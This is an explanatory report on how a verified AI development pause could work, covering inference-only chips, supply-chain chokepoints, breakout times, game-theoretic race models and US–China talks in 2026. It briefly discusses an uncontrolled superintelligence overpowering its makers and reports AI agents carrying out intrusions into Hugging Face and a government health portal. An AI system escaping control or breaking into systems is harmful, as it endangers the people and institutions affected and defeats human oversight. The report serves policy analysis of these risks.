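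A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips run the model on examples, measure its errors, calculate backwards through the model how each weight should change, and store the new weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips do this over and over, and that every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin. Inference only runs the model, without changing the weights. A chipmaker can therefore restrict the operations that only training needs and keep those that inference needs.

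With such chips, a company could still answer customers' questions, write software and operate AI agents. But it could not practically train a successor to its model, however many of the chips it bought, and neither could an AI system running on them. Holliday says chipmakers could also set the chips to run only approved models that had met safety standards. Krueger (2026) adds in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, another account by the authors, that the chips would be no more useful for training if they were stolen or smuggled abroad.

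The strictest version builds one model's weights into the chip. AI Central describes a commercial example from Taalas, which stores part of the model and does the matching multiplication in a single transistor. To switch to a new model, the factory changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers, and Taalas claims it can ship cards about two months after it receives the weights. Chinese researchers, including one from the chipmaker Cambricon, proposed a similar approach in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) because it should save energy.

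*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, October 2026) presents model-specific chips as one way of meeting the new rule. These chips have been hard to sell because a better model soon makes them obsolete, but the economist Barry Eichengreen and his two Berkeley co-authors expect a pause to remove that problem.

Not all chips now sold for inference would qualify. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia, AMD and others began dividing the work between two kinds of hardware in 2026. Specialised chips generate the answer, but general-purpose processors still process the user's prompt, because that takes a lot of parallel calculation. Those processors can also train models. The market is moving towards inference hardware on its own, but governments would still have to require chips that can process prompts and generate answers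 but cannot train models.

A developer might also combine the two types. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a finished model, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. The attempts are inference and can take up much of the computation. If legal chips are merely bad at training, a cheater could run the attempts on thousands of them and use a small hidden cluster to change the weights. Chips that run only approved models prevent this, because the model is no longer the approved one after the first change. A cheater could still have an approved model write training material for a different model, but would need other chips to do the training.

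### Stopping production at the narrowest points

The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Besides TSMC's factories, production relies on several inputs that have only one or a few suppliers.

| Input | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) |
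| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Refined rare earths | A few countries, above all China |
| High-purity quartz | A handful of places |

Eichengreen and colleagues note that shipping one ASML machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to move one in secret. PauseAI's *Building the pause button* identifies the three memory makers as another point of control. China's position in rare earths also gives Beijing some leverage, which may make the arrangement more acceptable to it than one that only Western governments could enforce.

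*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several ways to limit chip production. Governments could inspect factories, allow them to make only authorised designs, control machines and materials, or shut the factories down. The hardwired pause relies on authorised designs, since the factories keep working. This spares the chip industry but is harder to verify than a closure, which anyone can see. To find a forbidden function in a supposedly inference-only chip, inspectors would have to know the design and check finished chips against it.

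China has come closest to building its own chip supply chain. According to PauseAI, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make fairly advanced chips by 2024 with an older type of lithography machine, but many of the chips were defective. Fithian told Nautilus that China still needs foreign components and is not close to producing everything itself. He thinks a covert supply chain would be very hard to build if American and Chinese intelligence services were both looking for one. This answers the objection only if China takes part in the pause. Fithian thinks that if China refused, other countries could slow its industry considerably, but imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

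Export controls might have more effect in the short run. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and short of chips. That gives Beijing a reason to accept a pause before it falls further behind. But the shortage also pushes China to make its own chips, which would weaken both this plan and the sanctions in *A Narrow Path*.

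### Retiring the old chips

Inference-only chips would take time to design and produce in quantity. Until then, people would run AI on the training-capable chips they already have, and governments would have to find and register those chips and check that nobody trains models on them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend all their computing power on inference, and this simple rule could serve in the meantime. As the new chips arrived, owners would give up their old ones, which would have to be destroyed or kept under guard because stored chips could still be used to train models later.

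Existing stocks of chips are the most obvious weakness. One answer is that expensive hardware leaves records. Fithian points out that an American business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. Krueger says the working paper's analysis suggests that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

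Tax records would expose a company cheating its government, but they would be less useful against a government cheating another one, or for tracing chips already smuggled into China. Krueger's figure matches the most favourable case in Plan A's estimate of what a secret Chinese project could hide. Even the remaining 0.1% could be too much if the count came late. Plan A estimates that the world will have roughly 300 million H100s in 2029, and 0.1% of that is 300,000. Governments would have far fewer chips to trace if they began in 2026.

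The other answer is that a cheater would need a huge number of chips in one project. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheater who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade everyone that they were earning money from inference all that time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) offers some support. In its tests, a power meter outside the chips could usually expose training disguised as inference within a day, and the best disguise nearly doubled the computation needed.

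Fithian's chips are much newer than the H100, though. If each does the work of two or three H100s, the 300,000 missing ones would roughly match the computing power of the fleet that trained Astra. A cheater who owned all of them and could connect them might repeat that training run in about half a year. Missing chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners. That is the best reason to accept the paper's claim about cheating on this scale, and also a reason to worry more about one government than about many smugglers.

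### How leaving becomes slower

Once the old chips are gone, a state that leaves the agreement has to make training-capable chips again before it can race. The next table shows how long repeating Astra's training would take with the training-capable chips that remained. It uses a baseline of 100,000 chips for five months and assumes that the chips work together perfectly.

| Training-capable chips available | Time to repeat Astra's training |
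|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 42 years |

A longer breakout time lowers T and raises S, as Plan A's inspections do. It does so by giving the other states time to respond before the cheater has built anything decisive. Mutual restraint keeps much of its value because companies still earn money from existing models. Suppose R is 4 and P is 2, and that T is 3.5 and S is −2 while the old chips are still running. If T falls to 2.5 and S rises to 1 once those chips are retired, the required confidence drops from 89% to 40%.

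Holliday and Fithian study only the case in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can verify that the other has. So they assume an assurance game and try to make a mutual pause easier to reach. In the English version of their article with Eichengreen, published by Mint, they add that states are in a repeated game. Repetition deters cheating better when breakout is slow, because a cheated state then has time to punish the cheater before the race is over.

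The improvement comes late, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause like Plan A's, in which both sides stop improving their models while computing power keeps growing. That growth keeps shortening the breakout time, which is how long a secret project would need to catch up with the frozen frontier. If monitoring costs half as much as the paper assumes, the agreement can last until about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. Under a hardwired pause, new chips add nothing to a cheater's training capacity, so the breakout time should shrink more slowly and then start to grow. But it is shortest in the first years, when all the old chips still exist. Inspection would also be least reliable then, because developers are still working on the verification tools, as Fithian concedes.

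Better algorithms shorten the breakout time as well. If they made training ten times as efficient, each row of the table would need only the time given in the row above. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post about the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that any such policy may have a breakdown point at which training runs become too small for governments to stop. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that this limits the hardwired pause, which they think could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) would restrict research into better algorithms to gain more time, as MIRI would.

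Ten years is long enough to matter, and the reasons for expecting it are fairly good if both powers take part from the start. Chip factories are easy to find and have few suppliers, and a new supply chain takes many years to build. The estimate is much less reliable if a breakthrough makes old gaming hardware good enough, or if either government starts the pause with a hidden stock. Their own Mint article warns that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough enough count of existing chips, and that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for it.

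### Approved models and the way back to training

The plan also has to settle which models the new chips may run. *The Closing Window* would permit inference on existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers create one that is, governments would need to monitor inference too, for instance by checking that chips run only approved, harmless models. The hardwired pause would then need evaluators to approve models, much as the treaty does. If the treaty's institutes wrongly clear a model, its developer can train a stronger one, whereas if evaluators wrongly approve a model for inference-only chips, people can misuse it for years but can't use those chips to train its successor.

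Companies with approved models would face no new frontier competitors during the pause, and Mint warns that they could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. The lack of new competition could help win these companies' support, but states without an approved model would be paying them for a decade. Chinese leaders might object if most of the approved models were American.

The proposal would allow some training to continue in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These sites could let medical and scientific projects continue and give alignment researchers somewhere to experiment, which critics say a complete halt would not. But they would also hold the best remaining chips for a government that wanted to break out of the agreement, so each preserve would have to be small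 or well guarded.

Inspectors there would need to check that training runs stayed within agreed limits, not just that nobody was training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into tools that show only that chips are running permitted models. Checking training runs is probably harder, but only that kind of check allows some training to continue. Governments would also need tools for checking training runs at the end of a hardwired pause. Without them, they could keep the ban on training or lift it, but they could not agree on a limited amount and verify that everyone complied.

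## Would states gain from a mutual halt? What the formal models assume and find

The hardwired pause is meant for two governments that would each stop if they could verify that the other had. Researchers have built formal models to find out whether governments would want to stop on those terms, and have reached conflicting conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when self-interest alone would lead a state to accept a moratorium. The American research institute RAND has published two less hopeful models, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,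 2026). The second paper starts from a game that results in mutual sabotage.

Each model has two players, usually the United States and China, but the players choose between different things.

| Model | Choices | What the payoffs include | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Build ASI or refrain | Survival, which war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home all threaten | Assurance game |
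| Abraham and colleagues | Develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate | The value of being first or second, and a shared cost if anyone accelerates | Prisoner's dilemma if speed gains more than it costs, otherwise an assurance game |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race, or pause to make development safe | The value of winning, the winner's advantage and the cost of catastrophe | Anything from an unavoidable race to a voluntary pause |
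| Root | Options that include cooperation and sabotage | Economic growth at first, catastrophic risks in the last version | Mutual sabotage at first, possible cooperation in the last version |

### What a country gains by hurrying

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each decides whether to develop it at a baseline speed or to accelerate by shifting resources away from reducing risk. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. The country that is first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also lose K, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

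Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline speed. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from a half to 1 − x, which is worth

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If G is greater than K, the country accelerates whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If K is greater, the country prefers to hold back if its rival does, and the game is an assurance game. But if the rival accelerates, the country bears K either way and would only lose G by holding back. The formula for required confidence then reduces to G/K. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, then G is 20. With these values, a shared cost K of 15 produces a prisoner's dilemma. A shared cost of 25 produces an assurance game with a required confidence of 80%, and raising it to 80 lowers the required confidence to 25%.

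So the title of the RAND report describes only one of its two results, and the report doesn't estimate which applies. The model also doesn't include a halt. Even in the best outcome, one country still builds AGI, only more carefully, so the result bears more on a verified slowdown than on a plan like MIRI's. Another important simplification is that K is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer made disaster more likely, holding back would do some good even against a rival that raced, and the required confidence would be lower.

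In another version, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each country keeps to one speed throughout and G exceeds K by 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is far away. But companies usually hurry because they expect to earn more in the meantime, and in that case a longer wait for AGI makes accelerating more tempting. Each country can counter this by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. When AGI is distant enough, that threat works as long as two careful countries earn more per round than two hurried ones.

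### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues focus on the harm from losing control, which they allow to be much greater than the value of winning. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, or more if the loser shares in the benefits. A state that races is more likely to win, but the superintelligence it builds has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both sides equally. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and its system is certain to be safe.

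Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything and a small advantage matters a lot. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time. The paper's formulas give these levels of required confidence:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | No confidence is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
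| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| Above 8.9 | None needed |

At the bottom of the table, a purely selfish state pauses even if its rival races. These thresholds change a lot with the other assumptions. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty about the technology doubles, so that racing is less likely to secure a win, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

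The 15% comes from surveys that asked AI researchers about the danger of advanced AI in general. Roussel and colleagues attribute all of that danger to racing and none to development during a pause. Under their pause, both states keep working towards superintelligence and one of them eventually wins, so it isn't a halt.

This matters most when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides behaved alike, and that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader would pause even against a racing rival, since it would still win two times out of three with much less risk. The laggard would race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. A real halt, in which nobody wins, might appeal to the laggard more, and AI 2040 relies on this when it expects China to welcome an enforced tie.

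*The Selfish Moratorium*, the authors' essay about the paper for the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that governments still seem to care more about winning than about the danger. It expects this to change, and cites open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes as signs of growing concern. These are good evidence that more people are worried. But the model's result depends on the harm of a catastrophe relative to the prize, and governments may think that the prize is growing too.

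In a simpler model, the fear of losing the race has little to do with which game the states are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a mutual halt a value of zero. A state then prefers the halt to racing alone if the chance of losing control is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

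The post answers Hunter Ash, who argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a state that holds back can't retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold is 50% when catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and lower if catastrophe is worse. The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, so being unable to retaliate raises the required confidence but can't create a prisoner's dilemma.

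### Sabotage as an outcome and as a threat

Root lets the two powers attack each other's AI programmes. When they play only once, both choose sabotage, even though their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough might produce), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Only the last version, which includes accumulating risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, has conditions under which the powers would cooperate.

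The order of these steps explains much of the disagreement with Katzke and Futerman, who start with the dangers that Root adds last. In the earlier versions of Root's model, a state has to fear its rival's AGI but not its own.

The two RAND papers also differ on the effect of repeating the game. Repetition makes matters worse in Root's paper but can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' paper. Both results are possible, because repetition helps only if states can punish a cheater in a later round, and a sufficiently powerful weapon could leave nobody able to do so.

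Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard sabotage more favourably. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This can deter racing only if the sabotage depends on what the target does, because a state that expects to be attacked anyway might as well race. Rivals would therefore have to agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a bid for dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

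### The case that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that two assumptions behind the case for racing both count against it. The first is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the ability to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't try to estimate the chance of losing control.

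On these assumptions, a racing state risks being attacked before it finishes the project, because its rival would have little to lose by attacking compared with letting it finish. Rivals that didn't understand ASI would have no reason to attack, but they wouldn't be racing either. The state couldn't hide the project, because the data centres would be too large. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that implies a race too close to leave time for safety work.

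A state that wins the race may lose control of the system it builds, since a system that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers. The advantage would be decisive only if progress were extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system obeys, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, which would defeat the purpose if the United States had raced to protect democracy.

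In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and either 2 or 0 if only one races. As printed, the table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Swapping the 2 and the 0 fits the text, and a state would then need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back for it to do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still work.

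Another of their examples is much less encouraging. The United States is about to build ASI and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. Even a state that cares only about survival, as the theory requires, will build in this case, because it sees a 10% risk in building and a 20% risk in waiting. By the same reasoning, it would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

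Katzke and Futerman also say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race grows, but this doesn't always hold. If a mutual race and being cheated both become worse by the same amount, the gap grows but the required confidence stays the same.

### A worked example

In the following illustrative example, with invented payoffs, the same two states can be in either game depending on how dangerous they think racing is. Winning safely is worth 100, a rival's safe win −50, a catastrophe −100 and a mutual halt 60. The chance of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and in a shared race each side wins half of the time that there isn't one. This gives R = 60 and

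T = 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p,

S = −50(1 − p) − 100p = −50 − 50p,

P = 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q.

| Belief about the danger | R | T | P | S | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, q = 0.4 | 60 | 40 | −25 | −65 | Assurance game | Two thirds |
| p = 0.1, q = 0.15 | 60 | 80 | 6.25 | −55 | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough |

When the risk from one state racing alone (p) is 0.2, racing alone is worth exactly as much as a mutual halt. Above that point, the danger added by a second racer affects how confident a state must be that its rival will halt before halting is the better choice. At p = 0.3, the state must be 72% confident if a second racer adds no danger, and 43% confident if it raises the risk to 0.6. If the risk with two racers (q) is above 0.72, the state is better off holding back even when its rival races.

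The value of a halt matters as much as the danger does. If a halt is worth 80, perhaps because existing AI systems are very useful, a state prefers it to racing alone once p is above 0.1. If it is worth only 30, p has to be above 0.35. If a halt is worth 60 but a catastrophe costs 1,000, the game changes while p is still below 0.04. Two analysts could therefore agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about which game the states are in.

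### When governments disagree about the danger

None of these models covers two governments with different beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the same risks and rewards, Katzke and Futerman assume that both are well informed, and Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work. If one government believes p is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.1, with q at 0.4 and 0.15 as before, the worried government is in an assurance game and the sceptical one is in a prisoner's dilemma.

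Inspections could assure the worried government that its rival was complying, but would not give the sceptical government a reason to comply. If the worried government knows what its rival believes, it expects the rival to race. It then races too, because racing gives it −25 and halting alone gives it −65. By their own estimates, the worried government gets −25 and the sceptical one 6.25, when a mutual halt would have given each of them 60.

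A payment from the worried government to the sceptical one would secure a halt here only if it is worth more to the recipient than the giver loses by it, as might be true of access to technology that the giver has already developed. The sceptical government needs at least 20 more before a halt is as good for it as racing alone, and the worried government can give up at most 20 before it would rather race alone itself. If the worried government gave exactly 20, each would have to be completely certain that the other would halt.

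A penalty has the advantage that no state incurs it while the agreement holds. If sanctions reduced the sceptical government's payoff from racing alone by 40, it would be in an assurance game with a required confidence of 75%. Strong enough evidence of danger could have the same effect. But if the government raised its estimate of the danger only from 0.1 to 0.15, racing alone would still be worth 70 and it would still race.

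### Leaders who expect to control it

Whether a race is self-defeating depends on how ASI's power affects both the prize and the catastrophe. If a more powerful ASI triples both in the worked example, to 300 and −300, while a halt is still worth 60, a state must put the risk of catastrophe above 40% before it prefers the halt, up from 20%. If only the catastrophe triples, the threshold falls to 10%.

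The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks that governments alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake, which would make any arms control agreement very unstable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, a bigger advantage for the winner makes a pause harder to sustain.

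Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states want security rather than dominance. A state that only wants to survive gains no more from a safe win than from a reliable halt. If winning and the halt are both worth 60, any risk of catastrophe makes the halt better. Their conclusion depends on this assumption about motives at least as much as on the military power of ASI.

A leader who is confident of controlling the system will mostly disregard the second of their dangers, but not necessarily the first. In the example, if the government that puts p at 0.1 also saw an 11% chance that racing alone would start a war as bad as the catastrophe, a halt would be just as good as racing. Researchers disagree about whether such a war is likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United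 States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

The third danger, that a small group could use ASI to seize power, threatens the country but may not deter the people who make the decision. If they belong to that group, they might see it as an opportunity. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* added that an ageing leader might not want to wait, hoping that superintelligence would let them live much longer.

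### Leaders who discount the warnings

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no experience of anything like it. This weakens the case for restraint, because a government that doubts the warnings sees little danger in its own project, and a rival that doubts them has less reason to attack that project.

Katzke and Futerman can reply that a government that doesn't believe in ASI has no reason to race towards it. But it may still want the most capable AI for its economy and its army, and its companies could reach superintelligence without the government deciding to build it. Such a government would see a halt as giving up growth to prevent something imaginary. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works better as an answer to people who want to race because they think ASI would be decisive than as a prediction of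 what governments will do.

Doubting only that ASI would be decisive has a different effect. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Suppose a safe win is therefore worth only 70, while a rival's safe win is worth 10 because the loser remains secure and shares some of the benefits. The government that puts p at 0.1 and q at 0.15 would then prefer a halt to racing alone, with a required confidence of 74%. So a state can have good reason to stop even if ASI isn't decisive, although not the reason Katzke and Futerman give. But if the same doubts lead the government to lower p to 0.05, it faces a prisoner's dilemma again.

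### Leaders who care about rank

A government might also value being ahead for its own sake. In the example, a safe win puts a state 150 points ahead of its rival, while a halt and a catastrophe both leave the two states level. Suppose the government adds some fraction of that lead to its own payoff.

| Share of the lead that counts as a gain | Chance of catastrophe above which it prefers a halt to racing alone |
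|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One fifth | 30% |
| One half | 42% |
| All of it | 54% |

Even a modest interest in rank can change which game a government is playing. The government that believes the risk is 30% would only just be in a prisoner's dilemma if it counted a fifth of the lead in its payoff. A government that cared only about rank would race at any risk short of certainty, because it would see no difference between a halt and a catastrophe that destroyed both countries.

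Hardly any government would go that far, since a state can't benefit from its rank if it no longer exists. But rivals can't observe how much a government values being ahead, so leaders who constantly talk about winning may make a halt harder to reach even if they would privately accept one.

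## What governments and AI companies said they wanted in 2026

American leaders spent much of 2026 talking about winning the AI race. Chinese leaders talked about keeping AI under human control, and the heads of leading American AI companies asked for rules that would slow everyone down. These statements don't establish that Washington wants to win and the others want restraint, because most of them don't compare a joint halt (R) with racing alone against a rival that has stopped (T), which is the comparison that separates the two games.

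"We would slow down if others did" ranks a joint slowdown (R) above racing ahead while others slow down. A call for rules that bind everyone shows only that the speaker prefers a joint slowdown to a race (R to P), which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that says "We must stay ahead" may prefer winning to a joint slowdown, but it would say the same in an assurance game if it expected its rival to race.

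### Washington: guardrails, but also the lead

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence" or "SI", so its agreements on super intelligence are about AI in general, not only ASI.

On 24 September, while China's leader, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that intended to race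 could have signed it, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the companies want.

By November Trump had softened. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that the two of them would adopt "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Domestic pressure may explain the change as well as anything Xi told him does. Technology outages had recently led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and in the midterm elections voters of both parties had turned against the unlimited growth of data centres. He also said that he wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). The last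 remark is the closest he came to ranking the outcomes, and it suggests that he values T highly.

His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more defensive reason for racing. He told CNBC that "We must stay ahead" because attacks using AI came from Chinese models, and American frontier laboratories were the best protection against them. That would fit an assurance game in which Washington doubts that China would stop. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models carried out two well-known intrusions of 2026, into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, which weakens his claim about Chinese models. A government that only feared being overtaken would also have some interest in a verified freeze, since it would stop its rival too. None of the agreements that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 concerned the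 pace of development.

The administration's actions were consistent with Bessent's remarks. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are stronger evidence that Washington wants to keep its lead than a speech would be. They reveal less about why it wants the lead, because a government that feared Chinese cheating would impose them too.

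Trump also said he would penalise American companies that built data centres in other countries. That conflicts with AI 2040: Plan A, which would place new American data centres in Mongolia.

### What Beijing has and hasn't endorsed

Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone is hard to reconcile with what Xi said on the same visit. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen and also asked for joint work to prevent security risks, according to the state news agency Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

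Chinese officials usually combine such appeals with support for AI development. In May the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries should promote "the development and governance of AI", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked American visitors for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and objected to treating too many matters as questions of security or politics, VOV reported in *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). His objection was presumably aimed at export controls, among other things. Neither Xi nor these officials endorsed a slowdown, and the Chinese researchers who responded to American calls for one preferred targeted safeguards.

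This is a problem for Plan A, which assumes China would welcome an enforced tie. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, offers an explanation in VOA's report. He thinks the United States has an advantage, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Beijing believes that, accepting a tie would mean giving up a chance of winning. It may also have seen no point in asking for a slowdown that Trump was rejecting in public.

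China's chip purchases may show its intentions better than its speeches do. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence, and Bessent told CNBC that they were ordering few of them while China tried to "build out their own chip stack". He thought China was probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in making the controls look harmless, but if he is right about the orders, China is giving up computing power now to become independent later. A government planning a long race would do that, but so would one that wanted a halt and didn't trust the United States with control over its chips.

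Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is also courting other countries with open-source AI. Each model China releases makes a strict international limit harder to enforce, even if China releases it for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Bessent said then that one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", which both governments can want without slowing AI development. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first round took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States.

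After the September summit, each government published its own version of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In nearly identical texts, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting, and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither text commits either country to limit what its developers build. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but didn't adopt it.

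Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations for the next round of talks had begun, and the two sides set it for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unconfirmed whether they met that day, or what they agreed if they did.

The planned agenda at least shows what China and the United States thought they could discuss. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary linked to Chinese state media, names three possible subjects. The governments could define "major risk" and sort AI risks by severity. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country doesn't report one. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the commentator that the two sides had too little time for specific questions in September.

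Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up an incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. One incident they would likely report is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms it would reduce misperception. It would give little evidence of whether either government would stop if the other did. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

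In Shenzhen the presidents also reached an understanding that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI, according to Bessent. The governments left it out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, and Washington hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed before 2026.

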